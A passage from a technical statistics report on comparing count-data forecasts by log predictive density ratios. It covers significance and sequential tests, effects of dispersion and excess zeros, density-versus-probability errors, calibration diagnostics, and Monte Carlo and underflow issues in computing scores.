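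where $N_R$ and $N_B$ are the total numbers of earthquakes the models expected. Cells without earthquakes contribute only to the second term. Dividing by the number of earthquakes that occurred, $N$, gives the *information gain per earthquake*.

Rhoades and co-authors proposed two tests of this gain in 2011. The first is a paired t-test. It uses the difference between the two models' log rates in the cell where each earthquake happened. If these differences have standard deviation $s$ over $N$ earthquakes, the gain's standard error is $s/\sqrt N$. Suppose there were 25 earthquakes, the forecast totals were 30 for the rival model and 24 for the benchmark, and the log-rate differences have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 1. The gain is 0.60 − 6/25 = 0.36 nats per earthquake, its standard error is 0.2, and $t = 1.8$. With 24 degrees of freedom the two-sided 5 per cent threshold is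 2.06, so the gain is not significant.

Their other test, based on Wilcoxon's signed ranks, replaces the differences with their ranks, so it does not require a normal distribution, but it does assume that the differences are symmetric around their median. If they are skewed, the test can miss rare large losses, as the median does.

Both tests sensibly use the number of earthquakes as the sample size, since a map may have thousands of empty cells. They also treat the earthquakes as independent, although aftershocks are not. This assumption would be badly wrong for hospital counts, because it would treat the hundreds or thousands of patients in a single week in Tokyo as independent. The series of date totals is a much better basis for testing hospital forecasts.

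### Testing every week

Forecast scores arrive one date at a time. Repeating the test each week and stopping when the result is significant raises the chance of a false positive. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated forecasts at the boundary of the null hypothesis and applied a 5 per cent t-test to 600 observations. When they allowed the test to stop early after 150, 300 or 450 observations, it rejected the null 12 per cent of the time. With more stopping points, the rate rose to as much as 15 per cent.

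Their alternative works like betting against the benchmark. It applies to yes-or-no events, so a count forecast has to become a forecast of an event such as "35 or more patients". Starting with a capital of 1, the analyst multiplies it each week by

$$1 + \lambda\,\frac{\text{LPDR for the outcome that occurred}}{\text{size of the LPDR for the outcome that favours the benchmark}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the capital at risk, fixed before the outcome. If the benchmark gives the event a probability of 2 per cent and the rival 10 per cent, then with $\lambda = 0.1$ the capital shrinks by a tenth in a week without the event and grows 2.9-fold in a week with it. If the benchmark is at least as good as the rival at every date, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The analyst can therefore look every week and stop at any time.

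The drawback is lower power: the test misses real differences more often than a test with a fixed sample size. Power falls further at longer horizons, where Henzi and Ziegel have to average the results of several interleaved series of bets. Their null hypothesis is also very strong. As Choe and Ramdas point out, a rival forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days would make it false, so rejecting it does not show that the rival is better overall.

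Choe and Ramdas instead test the average difference up to each date. Their method produces a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each date, that with, say, 95 per cent probability all contain the true average up to their dates. They applied it to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, they found that bookmakers' odds had on average been better than the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts.

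The main theorems need score differences with a known bound, but the LPDR for counts has no such bound. Raising every probability below a small threshold to that threshold would create one, but the log score would then no longer be proper. For yes-or-no events, Choe and Ramdas offer a rescaled score that needs no truncation, though it normally gives a limit on only one side. For forecasts more than one step ahead, they provide tests but no tight confidence sequence.

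More recent methods relax the bound for other scores. Coelho constructs a confidence sequence for interval scores that works for outcomes of any size, because the two intervals limit how far apart their scores can be. A hospital could use it for weekly comparisons of two models' 95 per cent intervals, but not of their log scores. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends continuous monitoring to many models at once, but it assumes that very large score differences are exponentially rare. Its applications include COVID-19 deaths.

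## Which features of count data drive the ratio?

A significance test can show that one model forecasts better than another, but not why. With counts, the reason is often how wide the predictive distributions are or how much probability they assign to zero. A large ratio can also come from mistakenly comparing a probability with a density.

### Forecasts that are too narrow or too wide

The log score penalises a wrong variance even when the mean is right, and a normal approximation shows by how much. Suppose the counts have variance $V$, the forecast has variance $v$, and the forecast's mean is wrong by $b$. A normal forecast with mean $m$ has log density $-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v) - (y-m)^2/(2v)$ at the count $y$, and $(y-m)^2$ averages $V + b^2$. Subtracting the forecast's average score from that of the true distribution gives the expected loss:

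$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{V+b^2}{v} - 1 - \ln\frac{V}{v}\right).$$

If the mean is right, $b$ is zero and only the ratio of the two variances matters.

| Forecast variance as a multiple of the true variance | Expected loss per count, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.35 |
| 1/4 | 0.81 |
| 1/2 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.70 |

A forecast whose variance $v$ is a quarter of the true variance $V$ loses 0.81 nats per count, while one with four times the true variance loses 0.32. The loss grows in proportion to $V/v$ as the forecast gets narrower, but only with the logarithm of $v$ as it gets wider.

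The approximation works well for moderate counts. In an earlier example, a negative binomial forecast with mean 12 and size 5 lost 0.259 nats a week when the counts were Poisson with mean 12, and the formula gives the same figure. If the counts follow the negative binomial distribution from the surge example, with mean 10 and size 5, the Poisson benchmark loses 0.43 nats a week, and the formula gives 0.45.

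A Poisson forecast cannot allow for extra scatter because its variance must equal its mean. Suppose a hospital's weekly counts have mean 110 and variance 400, and a Poisson model forecasts a mean of 100. Its expected loss relative to the true distribution is about 1.31 nats a week, of which 0.81 comes from the narrow spread and 0.50 from the error in the mean. A negative binomial forecast with the same wrong mean but a variance of 400 loses about 0.125 nats. The same error of 10 patients adds four times as much loss under the Poisson forecast because the formula divides the squared error by the forecast's variance. The negative binomial forecast therefore gains about 1.18 nats a week over the Poisson, so the ratio of the probabilities they give the outcome has a geometric mean of about three.

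Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010), in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, consider two normal forecasts with the same mean but different variances, both wrong, which an analyst might get by fitting a model with and without the outliers. The forecast with the smaller variance looks better on the data used for fitting. On new data, the comparison depends on the squared errors. If the variances are 100 and 400, the forecast with the larger variance scores better once the average squared error exceeds 185, well below the midpoint of 250.

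Disk failures provide recent evidence of how much a forecast's spread can matter. In *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, Amer and Long (2026) forecast failures at a storage company over nine test periods from 2018 to the first half of 2026, with 24,975 failures in all. One of their models estimates a failure rate for each type of drive. It scored 2,046 nats higher with a distribution that allowed for uncertainty about each type's rate than with a Poisson distribution that used the estimated mean.

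That change reversed a comparison with a regression model. The regression was 722 nats ahead when both models made Poisson forecasts, but its Poisson forecast was 1,323 nats behind the version with uncertainty. Amer and Long warn that the second comparison is not like for like, because they gave the regression no such distribution. Their score also uses the joint probability of all the counts in a test period, so some of the gain probably comes from dependence between months, since a drive type that fails unusually often in one month is likely to do so in others.

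Even the wider distribution was too narrow, because it did not allow for unusually good or bad years. Adding random yearly changes, for the whole fleet and for each drive type, gained about another 2,050 nats over a comparable model without them and improved the score in all nine periods. For 169 well-observed combinations of drive type and year, the share of counts inside the 95 per cent intervals rose from 44 to 92 per cent. A more flexible curve for how failure rates change with age gained only about 600 nats. Amer and Long used the same test years while developing their models, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

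### Zeros and slow-selling goods

Overdispersion can also come from an excess of zeros. A spare part may have no demand in most months and then sell several units at once. Two common distributions give zero a probability of its own.

A *zero-inflated Poisson* distribution gives a certain zero with probability $\pi$ and an ordinary Poisson count otherwise:

$$P(0) = \pi + (1-\pi)e^{-\lambda}, \qquad P(y) = (1-\pi)\frac{\lambda^y e^{-\lambda}}{y!} \quad (y \ge 1).$$

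A *hurdle* distribution first determines whether there is any demand, then draws a positive count from a separate distribution. In the version that Snyder and colleagues use, demand occurs with probability $p$, and its size is one plus a Poisson count:

$$P(0) = 1-p, \qquad P(y) = p\,\frac{\lambda^{y-1}e^{-\lambda}}{(y-1)!} \quad (y \ge 1).$$

In this example, a part has no demand in 60 per cent of months and an average demand of 2 in the others, so its overall mean demand is 0.8. The benchmark is a Poisson forecast with that mean. The table compares it with zero-inflated, hurdle and negative binomial (size 0.6) forecasts, which all have mean 0.8 and give zero a probability of about 60 per cent.

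| Demand in the month | Poisson probability | LPDR, zero-inflated | LPDR, hurdle | LPDR, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.449 | +0.29 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| 1 | 0.359 | −0.79 | −0.89 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.144 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 0.038 | +0.58 | +0.65 | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | +1.96 | +1.61 | +2.33 |

All three rival forecasts gain 0.29 nats over the benchmark in a month without demand, so their ranking depends only on the minority of months with demand. The negative binomial gives the most probability to demands of 1 and 5, while the hurdle forecast gives the most to demands of 2 and 3.

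Snyder and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind on monthly demand for car parts from a US manufacturer. They kept the 1,046 parts that had demand in at least ten of the 51 months and some demand in both the first 15 and the last 15 months. The variance of demand averaged 1.9 times the mean. They fitted the models to the first 45 months and held out the last six.

Both columns below cover one-month forecasts. Each value is 100 times the log ratio of a model's accuracy measure to that of a Poisson forecast with a constant mean. A positive value means the model was more accurate than the Poisson forecast. The "moving mean" models update the mean after each month's demand but pull it back towards a long-run average.

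| Forecast | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, constant mean | 0 | 0 |
| Hurdle, constant mean | 12.0 | 0 |
| Negative binomial, constant mean | 14.5 | 0 |
| Poisson, moving mean | 10.9 | 15.4 |
| Hurdle, moving mean | 16.9 | 12.8 |
| Negative binomial, moving mean | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Zero every month | −∞ | 68.4 |

The three forecasts with a constant mean have identical absolute errors, because Snyder and colleagues used the mean as the point forecast. Only the log score distinguishes them. The value 14.5 corresponds to 0.145 nats per part. The definition of the score implies that this is a total over the six months, but its size looks more like a monthly average, since a correct hurdle forecast for the hypothetical part above would gain 0.13 nats every month.

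Allowing the mean to change reduces the negative binomial's lead over the Poisson from 14.5 to 9.6, so some of the apparent overdispersion was due to a change in average demand.

The hurdle forecast trailed the negative binomial with both kinds of mean, even though it seems well suited to occasional demand. Snyder and colleagues found much the same for the zero-inflated Poisson in earlier tests on these data. No distribution was best for every part. When they chose a model for each part with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, they got a negative binomial for 36 per cent of parts, a Poisson for 34 per cent and a hurdle for 30 per cent. Forecasts from these models scored 18.6, below the 20.5 from using the negative binomial with a moving mean for every part.

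The last row of the table shows the danger of absolute error. A forecast of zero every month had about half the absolute error of the Poisson benchmark, far better than any real model. Anyone who relied on it would hold no stock at all. As with the slow-selling spaghetti, zero minimises the average absolute error for any part with no demand in more than half of months. The log score of the all-zero forecast is perfect until the first sale, then minus infinity. (Some competitions limit this penalty, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that the limit used in the US FluSight challenge made the score improper.)

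Kolassa's *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting* examines the same problem in two datasets of daily retail sales. Kolassa criticizes the mean absolute error and two scaled versions of it, and instead uses proper scores and a check based on the cumulative probability of each count to compare models with and without explanatory variables.

*Analyzing count data using a time series model* (2020) also rejects squared error for counts, citing Kolassa. Squared error cannot distinguish between forecasts that have the same mean. It does avoid favoring all-zero forecasts, since for the imaginary part the average squared error is 2.00 when forecasting 0 and 1.36 when forecasting the true mean.

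### Comparing a probability with a density

Many forecasters model the logarithm of a count with a normal distribution, because the logarithm of a large count often behaves more regularly than the count itself. The model then gives a density for $\ln y$, which is not comparable with another model's probability for $y$. Converting it to a density for the count requires a change of variable:

$$f_Y(y) = \frac{f_{\ln Y}(\ln y)}{y}, \qquad \ln f_Y(y) = \ln f_{\ln Y}(\ln y) - \ln y.$$

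Forgetting the last term raises the log score by $\ln y$, which is 6.9 nats at a count of 1,000.

Suppose the benchmark forecast is negative binomial with mean 1,000 and size 25. The rival model forecasts $\ln y$ with a normal distribution that has mean $\ln 1{,}000$ and standard deviation 0.2. The two forecasts of the count are nearly the same, and both have a standard deviation of roughly 200. If the count is 1,000, the benchmark's log score is −6.23. The rival's density for $\ln y$ is 1.99, so its uncorrected log score is +0.69 and the ratio appears to be +6.92. After the correction, the rival's score is −6.22 and the ratio is +0.02.

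Over 34 weeks with counts near 1,000, this mistake would add about 235 nats to the rival's total. A positive log score proves the error, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the error can also produce negative scores, since a wide distribution for $\ln y$ can have a density below 1 everywhere.

The change of variable still gives a density for a continuous quantity. To get a probability for the count itself, one integrates the forecast from $y - 0.5$ to $y + 0.5$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the continuous forecast on the scale of the counts, then

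$$P(y) = F(y+0.5) - F(y-0.5) \quad (y \ge 1), \qquad P(0) = F(0.5).$$

The rule assigns to zero all the probability below 0.5, so that the probabilities add up to one. The integral and the corrected density are almost equal at a count of 1,000, but the difference matters at low counts. For example, a normal forecast with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a density of 0.24 at zero, but the probability of zero is 0.31 because it includes the part of the curve over negative numbers.

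Gidaro and Harvill (2024) use another convention in *Evaluating Approximations of Count Distributions and Forecasts for Poisson-Lindley Integer Autoregressive Processes*. They give each count $y$ the normal probability between $y-1$ and $y$, which moves the distribution up by half a count. If the original mean was right, this shift lowers the expected log predictive density by about $0.125/v$ nats, where $v$ is the forecast variance. The loss is about 0.125 nats when the variance is 1 but negligible when it is 100.

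Even with a proper conversion, a normal forecast is often a poor choice for low counts. *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes* (Homburg, Weiß and colleagues, 2019) compared point forecasts from normal approximations with those from the true count models. In one set of Poisson series with means from 1 to 5 and strong dependence between dates, the approximate median forecasts had 1.5 to 3 times the absolute error of the correct ones. The approximation improved as the mean rose.

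Changing the scale of the counts does not change the ratio when the forecasts are already sets of probabilities. The event "12 patients" is the same as the event "$\ln(y+1)$ equals $\ln 13$", so each model gives it the same probability on either scale. This holds for any one-to-one relabelling, such as dividing the counts by a fixed population to get rates. If both models give densities for $\ln y$, converting them to densities for $y$ subtracts $\ln y$ from each log density, and these terms cancel in the ratio.

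Grouping counts, by contrast, can change the ratio, because it merges counts that may have different ratios. In the surge example, if the hospital records only whether it had at least 20 patients, the ratio changes from −0.50 to −0.06 for a week with 12 patients and from +4.88 to +2.84 for a week with 25.

### Finding out why a model loses

A total LPDR does not show whether the worse model had the wrong mean or the wrong spread. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, therefore recommend combining proper scores with two diagnostic plots. They demonstrate these tools on regression models for patent counts and on forecasts of larynx cancer cases in Germany.

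One of the plots is a histogram based on the *probability integral transform* (PIT), which is the cumulative probability $F(y)$ that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a continuous quantity, the PIT values of a correct forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For counts they are not, because $F$ rises in jumps. One remedy is to draw a random number between $F(y-1)$ and $F(y)$ for each observation. Czado and colleagues avoid this extra randomness as follows:

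1. For each observed count, find the interval from $F(y-1)$ to $F(y)$, taking $F(-1)$ as zero.
2. Spread the observation evenly over that interval.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, usually ten, and add up the share of each observation that falls in each bin.
4. Divide by the number of observations.

For example, a Poisson forecast with mean 10 has $F(11) = 0.697$ and $F(12) = 0.792$. A week with 12 patients therefore puts 3 per cent of its weight in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 and 97 per cent in the next one. A week with 25 patients puts all its weight in the last bin.

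If the forecast is right, each of the ten bins should hold about 10 per cent of the observations. If the counts instead follow the negative binomial distribution from the surge example, the Poisson benchmark's lowest bin would hold 25 per cent of the observations on average, its highest 20 per cent, and the two middle bins about 6 per cent each. According to *Comparison of Stochastic Claims Reserving Models in Insurance* (2015), a U shape like this one means that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump means that they are too wide, and a slope means that they are biased. If the bars rise to the right, the counts tend to be higher than forecast.

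This would distinguish two of the imperfect forecasts of the Poisson count with mean 12. The negative binomial with the right mean would show a hump because its variance is too large, and the Poisson with mean 10 would show a slope because its mean is too low.

Spreading each observation is also statistically better than drawing a random number. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that spreading gives the same result as averaging over infinitely many random draws. This removes the noise from the random draws, which makes tests based on the transform more powerful.

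A flat histogram does not prove that a forecast is good. A model that forecast the long-run distribution of counts every week would have a nearly flat histogram over a long enough test, even if it ignored all the information that helped predict the next week's count. A model that used that information well would get a better log score.

The other plot that Czado and colleagues recommend, the *marginal calibration diagram*, compares the predicted and observed distributions of the counts over the whole test. It is particularly useful for zeros. For the imaginary spare part, the Poisson model predicts no demand in 45 per cent of months, but the true figure is 60 per cent. The topmodels software guide, *graphical evaluation methodology*, recommends a *rootogram* for counts, which shows the observed and expected frequency of each value.

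These checks can reveal faults even in the model with the best log score. Amer and Long let each type of drive have its own pattern of wear, which raised the total log score by about 190 to 220 nats over their best model with a shared pattern. Yet the median forecasts of fleet failures, added up over the nine periods, were 50 to 73 per cent too high, compared with 4 per cent too low for the shared-pattern model. The 95 per cent intervals contained the fleet total in only four or five of the nine periods, compared with all nine for the shared-pattern model. Amer and Long could not establish the cause, and they advise against using the higher-scoring versions to forecast the number of failures.

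## How is the predictive probability computed, and what can be done when it underflows?

Every log score so far used a known predictive probability. Many count models have no formula for this probability, so the forecaster has to estimate it by simulation. Even with a formula, a computer may return zero for a positive probability.

### Formulas, parameter draws and simulated counts

The predictive probability is easy to compute when it has a closed form, meaning a formula that gives it directly. The negative binomial forecast in the surge example has one, even though it averages over an unknown Poisson mean.

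Closed forms are rarer at longer horizons. If each week's mean depends on the previous week's count, a two-week forecast has to allow for every count $x$ that could occur in between:

$$p(y_{t+2} \mid y_{1:t}) = \sum_{x=0}^{\infty} p(x \mid y_{1:t})\; p(y_{t+2} \mid y_{1:t},\, y_{t+1}=x).$$

A computer can calculate this sum for a small hospital if the model's parameters are known. They usually are not, so the forecast must also average over their possible values.

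Bayesian software typically describes the unknown parameters by a few thousand *posterior draws*, which are sets of parameter values sampled according to their probability given the data. Pajor and colleagues use such draws to estimate an $s$-step probability as follows:

1. Draw a set of parameters $\theta^{(j)}$, and any unobserved quantities in the model, using only data up to the forecast origin.
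2. Simulate a path of counts $\tilde y^{(j)}$ for the $s-1$ dates between the origin and the date being forecast.
3. Compute the probability that the model gives to the observed count, conditional on these parameters and this path.
4. Repeat $m$ times and average:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p\big(y_{t+s} \mid y_{1:t},\, \tilde y^{(j)}_{t+1:t+s-1},\, \theta^{(j)}\big).$$

The path must be simulated even if the real counts are now known, because the forecaster did not have them at the origin. A one-step forecast has no dates between the origin and the target, so step 2 is not needed.

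This method requires a formula for the conditional probability in step 3, which most count models have. In the synthesis model of Kobayashi and colleagues, for example, the count has a Poisson distribution given the draws of the weights, the prefecture's cluster and the simple models' forecasts.

If a model is only a simulation program, one can instead simulate the count itself $M$ times and estimate the predictive probability as the share of simulated counts that equal the observed one. This does not work for continuous quantities, because an exact match has probability zero.

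The $s$-step ratio in this report covers only the last date, but "multi-step" can mean something else in software. A guide from Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian models, defines the $M$-step score as the log of the joint probability of all the next $M$ values. In its example, which uses annual water levels of Lake Huron, the total is −92.31 for one-step forecasts and −405.52 for four-step forecasts. The gap is mostly because each four-step score covers four years.

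### How accurate the estimates are

Counting matches wastes information, because each simulated count contributes only a one or a zero. If the true probability is $p$, the standard error of the share, relative to $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Mp}}.$$

If an outcome has probability 0.001, on average one in 1,000 simulated counts will equal it, but the chance that none of the 1,000 will is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37 per cent. The estimated probability is then zero and the log score is minus infinity.

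The negative binomial from the surge example, with mean 10 and size 5, has a known formula, which provides a check on both kinds of estimate. In the table, one method uses 1,000 independent draws of the Poisson mean, and the other uses 1,000 independent simulated counts.

| Observed count | True probability | Chance that no simulated count matches | Relative standard error, share of matches | Relative standard error, average of conditional probabilities |
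|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0577 | about 0 | 13% | 2.2% |
| 25 | 0.00387 | 2% | 51% | 10% |
| 40 | 0.000051 | 95% | 445% | 62% |
| 60 | 0.00000007 | 99.99% | 11,900% | 1,010% |

For a count of 25, the share of matches is as accurate as the average only with about 26 times as many simulations. For a count of 60, both estimates are useless.

Posterior draws are usually correlated, so the errors are often larger than these. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, tested the two approaches with correlated draws. They simulated a continuous quantity whose true predictive distribution they knew. Under the log score, averaging the conditional densities from 50 parameter draws approximated that distribution better than fitting a smooth curve to 20,000 simulated outcomes.

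They found the same pattern in forecasts of US economic growth for 74 quarters. When they repeated each calculation across 16 simulation runs, the scores based on conditional densities varied least. Their proof that this method converges under the log score covers only quantities with a bounded range, though they expect the result to hold more widely. They recommend the method in general and note that it also works with Poisson and negative binomial models.

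One shortcut is to fit a normal distribution to the simulated counts and score that distribution. Krüger and colleagues show that the resulting ranking depends only on the mean and variance of the simulations. Predicting the right number of zeros, for example, helps a model only through its effect on the mean and variance.

### Why the logged estimate is too low

Both estimates of the probability are right on average, but their logarithms are not. Since $\ln x \le x - 1$,

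$$E\left[\ln \frac{\hat p}{p}\right] \le E\left[\frac{\hat p}{p}\right] - 1 = 0,$$

so the estimated log score is too low on average. To see by how much, write $\hat p = p(1+\varepsilon)$, where the relative error $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $v$. For small errors, $\ln(1+\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2/2$, which gives

$$E[\ln \hat p] \approx \ln p - \frac{v}{2}.$$

For a count of 12 in the table, this bias is 0.0082 nats for the share of matches and 0.00025 for the average of conditional probabilities. Over 1,598 similar cells, as many as in the Japanese study, it would lower the total score by about 13 nats for the share of matches and about 0.4 for the average. If the benchmark has a closed form, its score has no such bias, so the whole reduction counts against the model being compared with it. If both models are simulated, the bias is larger for whichever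 gives the outcome less probability, so it exaggerates the better model's advantage.

The random error of the share's total would be only about 5 nats, because independent errors partly cancel. In *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) make it a central argument for removing bias that the bias grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the random error grows only with its square root.

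Strictly, the expected log of the share of simulations that match the observed count is minus infinity, because there is always some chance of no match. A common fix is to add one to both the number of matches and the number of simulations, which prevents infinite scores but makes rare outcomes look too likely. With 1,000 simulations and no match, the log score becomes ln(1/1,001) = −6.9. The true log score for the count of 60 is −16.5, so the fix overstates the score by almost 10 nats. Van Opheusden and colleagues find that, with $M$ simulations, the fix adds a nat or more for any outcome with a probability of at most $1/(2M)$, and they warn that such errors can reverse a comparison.

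Their alternative is to keep simulating until a count matches. If the first match is simulation number $K$, the estimated log score is

$$-\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{K-1}\right),$$

or zero if $K = 1$. A first match on the fourth attempt gives −1.83. The term $1/k$ appears only if the first $k$ attempts all miss, which has probability $(1-p)^k$, so the expected value is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k} = \ln p.$$

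The estimate is therefore unbiased. Its standard deviation is never more than 1.28 nats per observation, but the standard deviation of the total over 1,598 cells could reach 51 nats, so one would need to average many repeats. The method also needs $1/p$ simulations on average, which is 17 for the count of 12 and 14 million for the count of 60. It suits models that can only be simulated and outcomes that are not too rare. When the conditional probabilities have a formula, averaging them is usually better.

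### Three kinds of zero

A predictive probability of zero can have three causes, and each needs a different response.

The model may actually rule out the outcome. *Bayesian Inference of Mixing and Transmission Heterogeneity in Stratified Disease Surveillance Models* (Moran, Trangucci and Madsen, 2026) fits COVID-19 cases in Michigan with a model in which new cases cannot exceed the estimated number of people still susceptible. A higher count would have a probability of exactly zero, so the correct log score would be minus infinity, and a more accurate calculation would not change it.

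Simulations may fail to produce an outcome even though it is possible. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare this to losing 100 bets in a row on a slot machine. The chance of winning is probably low, but it could be 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent or zero, which are very different on a log scale. After 1,000 independent simulations without a match, the 95 per cent upper limit for the probability is 0.003. The log score is then probably below −5.8, but the simulations put no lower limit on it. One needs to run more simulations or, if possible, average conditional probabilities.

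The last cause is underflow, where the probability is positive but too small for the computer's number format. Its logarithm still fits in that format, and one can usually recover it exactly.

You can tell the three apart by computing the log probability directly from the model's formula. If the result is finite, the model assigned the outcome a nonzero probability.

### When a probability underflows

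Most statistical software stores numbers in *double precision*, a format with about 16 significant digits. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the limits of this and other formats. The smallest positive number that double precision stores with full accuracy is about $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ (natural logarithm −708). Smaller numbers lose digits, and those below about $4.9 \times 10^{-324}$ (logarithm −744) become zero. In single precision, which is common on graphics processors, the corresponding logarithms are −87 and −103.

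Large counts easily produce such extreme numbers. Under a Poisson forecast with mean 10,000, the probability underflows in double precision once the count is about 41 per cent above the mean. With a mean of 1,000, the count has to be about 140 per cent above it. Underflow is therefore most likely in large units whose forecasts are too narrow.

Suppose that 15,000 patients are in hospital. The rival forecast was Poisson with mean 10,000 and the benchmark was Poisson with mean 16,000. Their log probabilities are

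$$\ln p_R = 15{,}000 \ln 10{,}000 - 10{,}000 - \ln(15{,}000!) = -1{,}087.70,$$

$$\ln p_B = 15{,}000 \ln 16{,}000 - 16{,}000 - \ln(15{,}000!) = -37.65.$$

The computer can store the benchmark's tiny probability, but the rival's underflows to zero, so software that takes the logarithm afterwards reports a log ratio of minus infinity. The true log ratio is −1,087.70 + 37.65 = −1,050.05. A negative binomial forecast with the same mean as the rival's and a size of 5 would have had a log score of −10.2, far from the underflow limit.

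The next table shows what happens when either or both probabilities underflow. The forecasts are all Poisson and the count is 15,000.

| Rival's mean | Benchmark's mean | Which probability underflows | Computed log ratio | True log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16,000 | rival's | −∞ | −1,050.05 |
| 16,000 | 10,000 | benchmark's | +∞ | +1,050.05 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | both | not a number | +580.41 |

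Zero divided by zero is undefined, so in the last row the software returns "not a number" (NaN). Subtracting the two logarithms gives the same result, because minus infinity subtracted from itself is also undefined. Some programs stop with an error instead. Many plotting programs leave a gap at such a value, as in the curves of the COVID-19 study.

Two other calculations can fail even when the forecasts are good. One is evaluating the Poisson formula directly. The factorial overflows for any count above 170, because 171! is too large for double precision, and the factor $e^{-\mu}$ underflows once the mean $\mu$ exceeds about 745. A forecast with mean 1,000 gives a count of 1,000 a probability of 0.0126, but direct evaluation fails to compute it.

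Multiplying probabilities across cells can also cause underflow. If each outcome had a probability of 0.05, the product would underflow after about 250 cells, although the sum of the logarithms would be only about −750.

### Computing the score in logs

The remedy is never to convert a very small log probability back into a probability. The steps are:

1. For each draw $j$, compute the log probability $\ell_j$ directly. For a Poisson forecast with mean $\mu_j$,

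$$\ell_j = y \ln \mu_j - \mu_j - \ln\Gamma(y+1).$$

2. Find the largest of these values, $a = \max_j \ell_j$. If it is minus infinity, every draw rules the outcome out, so return minus infinity.
3. Average the probabilities by the *log-sum-exp* method:

$$\ln \hat p = a + \ln \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\ell_j - a} - \ln m.$$

4. Do the same for the other model, then subtract the benchmark's log score from the rival's.

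A forecast with a closed form needs only steps 1 and 4, with one value of $\ell$. The log-gamma function $\ln\Gamma(y+1)$ equals $\ln(y!)$, and software computes it without ever forming the factorial. For a negative binomial forecast with mean $\mu$ and size $k$, the log probability is

$$\ell = \ln\Gamma(y+k) - \ln\Gamma(k) - \ln\Gamma(y+1) + k \ln\frac{k}{k+\mu} + y \ln\frac{\mu}{k+\mu}.$$

Most packages have an option that returns log probabilities. In R, `dpois(15000, 10000, log = TRUE)` gives −1,087.70, whereas `log(dpois(15000, 10000))` gives minus infinity.

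Suppose three draws give log probabilities of −1,000, −1,002 and −1,010. All three probabilities underflow, so an ordinary average would be zero. Subtracting the maximum leaves 0, −2 and −10, whose exponentials are 1, 0.1353 and 0.00005. The result is

$$-1{,}000 + \ln(1.1354) - \ln 3 = -1{,}000.97.$$

After the subtraction, the largest term is always 1, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that any term that underflows is therefore negligible by comparison. They also prove that the method's rounding errors are about as small as those of the ordinary formula when nothing underflows.

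Two mistakes are easy to make here. The first is averaging the logarithms, which gives −1,004 in this example and in general penalises a model for uncertainty about its parameters. The second is forgetting to subtract $\ln m$, which adds 6.9 nats to every score with 1,000 draws and 8.3 with 4,000. This error cancels from the ratio only if both models have the same number of draws. Stan's guide avoids the omission by providing separate functions for the log of a sum and the log of a mean.

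### Averages that depend on one or two draws

Log-sum-exp correctly averages the available draws, but it doesn't show whether there were enough of them. In the example with three draws, the first contributes 88 per cent of the average, so a new set of draws could easily give a very different answer.

For the count of 60 in the earlier table, the log score estimated from 1,000 draws is typically about −21, when the true value is −16.5. Most of the true probability of this count comes from Poisson means around 43, but the forecast assigns a probability of only about five in a million to means that high. The largest mean among 1,000 draws is usually about 30, and that draw supplies most of the average. The software gives no warning because nothing has underflowed.

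Agrawal and Domke show in *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation* (2025) that this problem can arise even when the posterior draws are exact. The estimates quickly become unreliable as the test data differ more from the training data. In an earlier version, *Understanding and mitigating difficulties in posterior predictive evaluation* (2024), they report that the problem also worsens with the number of unknown quantities in the model and with the size of the test set relative to the training set.

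Joint scores are more prone to Monte Carlo error than single-unit scores. In a simulation study, Moran and colleagues jointly scored the counts in 72 cells, each a combination of region and age group. They multiplied the 72 conditional probabilities for each draw and averaged the products over 6,000 draws per model. Suppose the log probability of each cell is roughly normally distributed across draws, with a variance of 0.1. The relative standard error of a single cell's average probability is then 0.4 per cent. If the 72 cells vary independently, their joint log probability has a variance of 7.2, and the relative standard error rises to 47 per cent.

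Moran and colleagues left this simulation error out of their standard errors because they considered it negligible next to the variation between their 200 simulated datasets. That is reasonable for the random part, which averages out over datasets, but the downward bias remains. The bias probably didn't change their main result, since in the most favourable setting their model gave the outcome between 3.6 and 13.2 times as much probability as its competitor, a log ratio of 1.3 to 2.6 nats.

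A simple check is to report the largest draw's share of the average, $e^{\ell_j - a}$ divided by the sum of all such terms, for the cells with the worst scores. It also helps to repeat the whole calculation with different random seeds, as Krüger and colleagues did. If the LPDR changes by several nats between runs, differences between models must be much larger than that to be meaningful. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because every run may miss the same rare draws.

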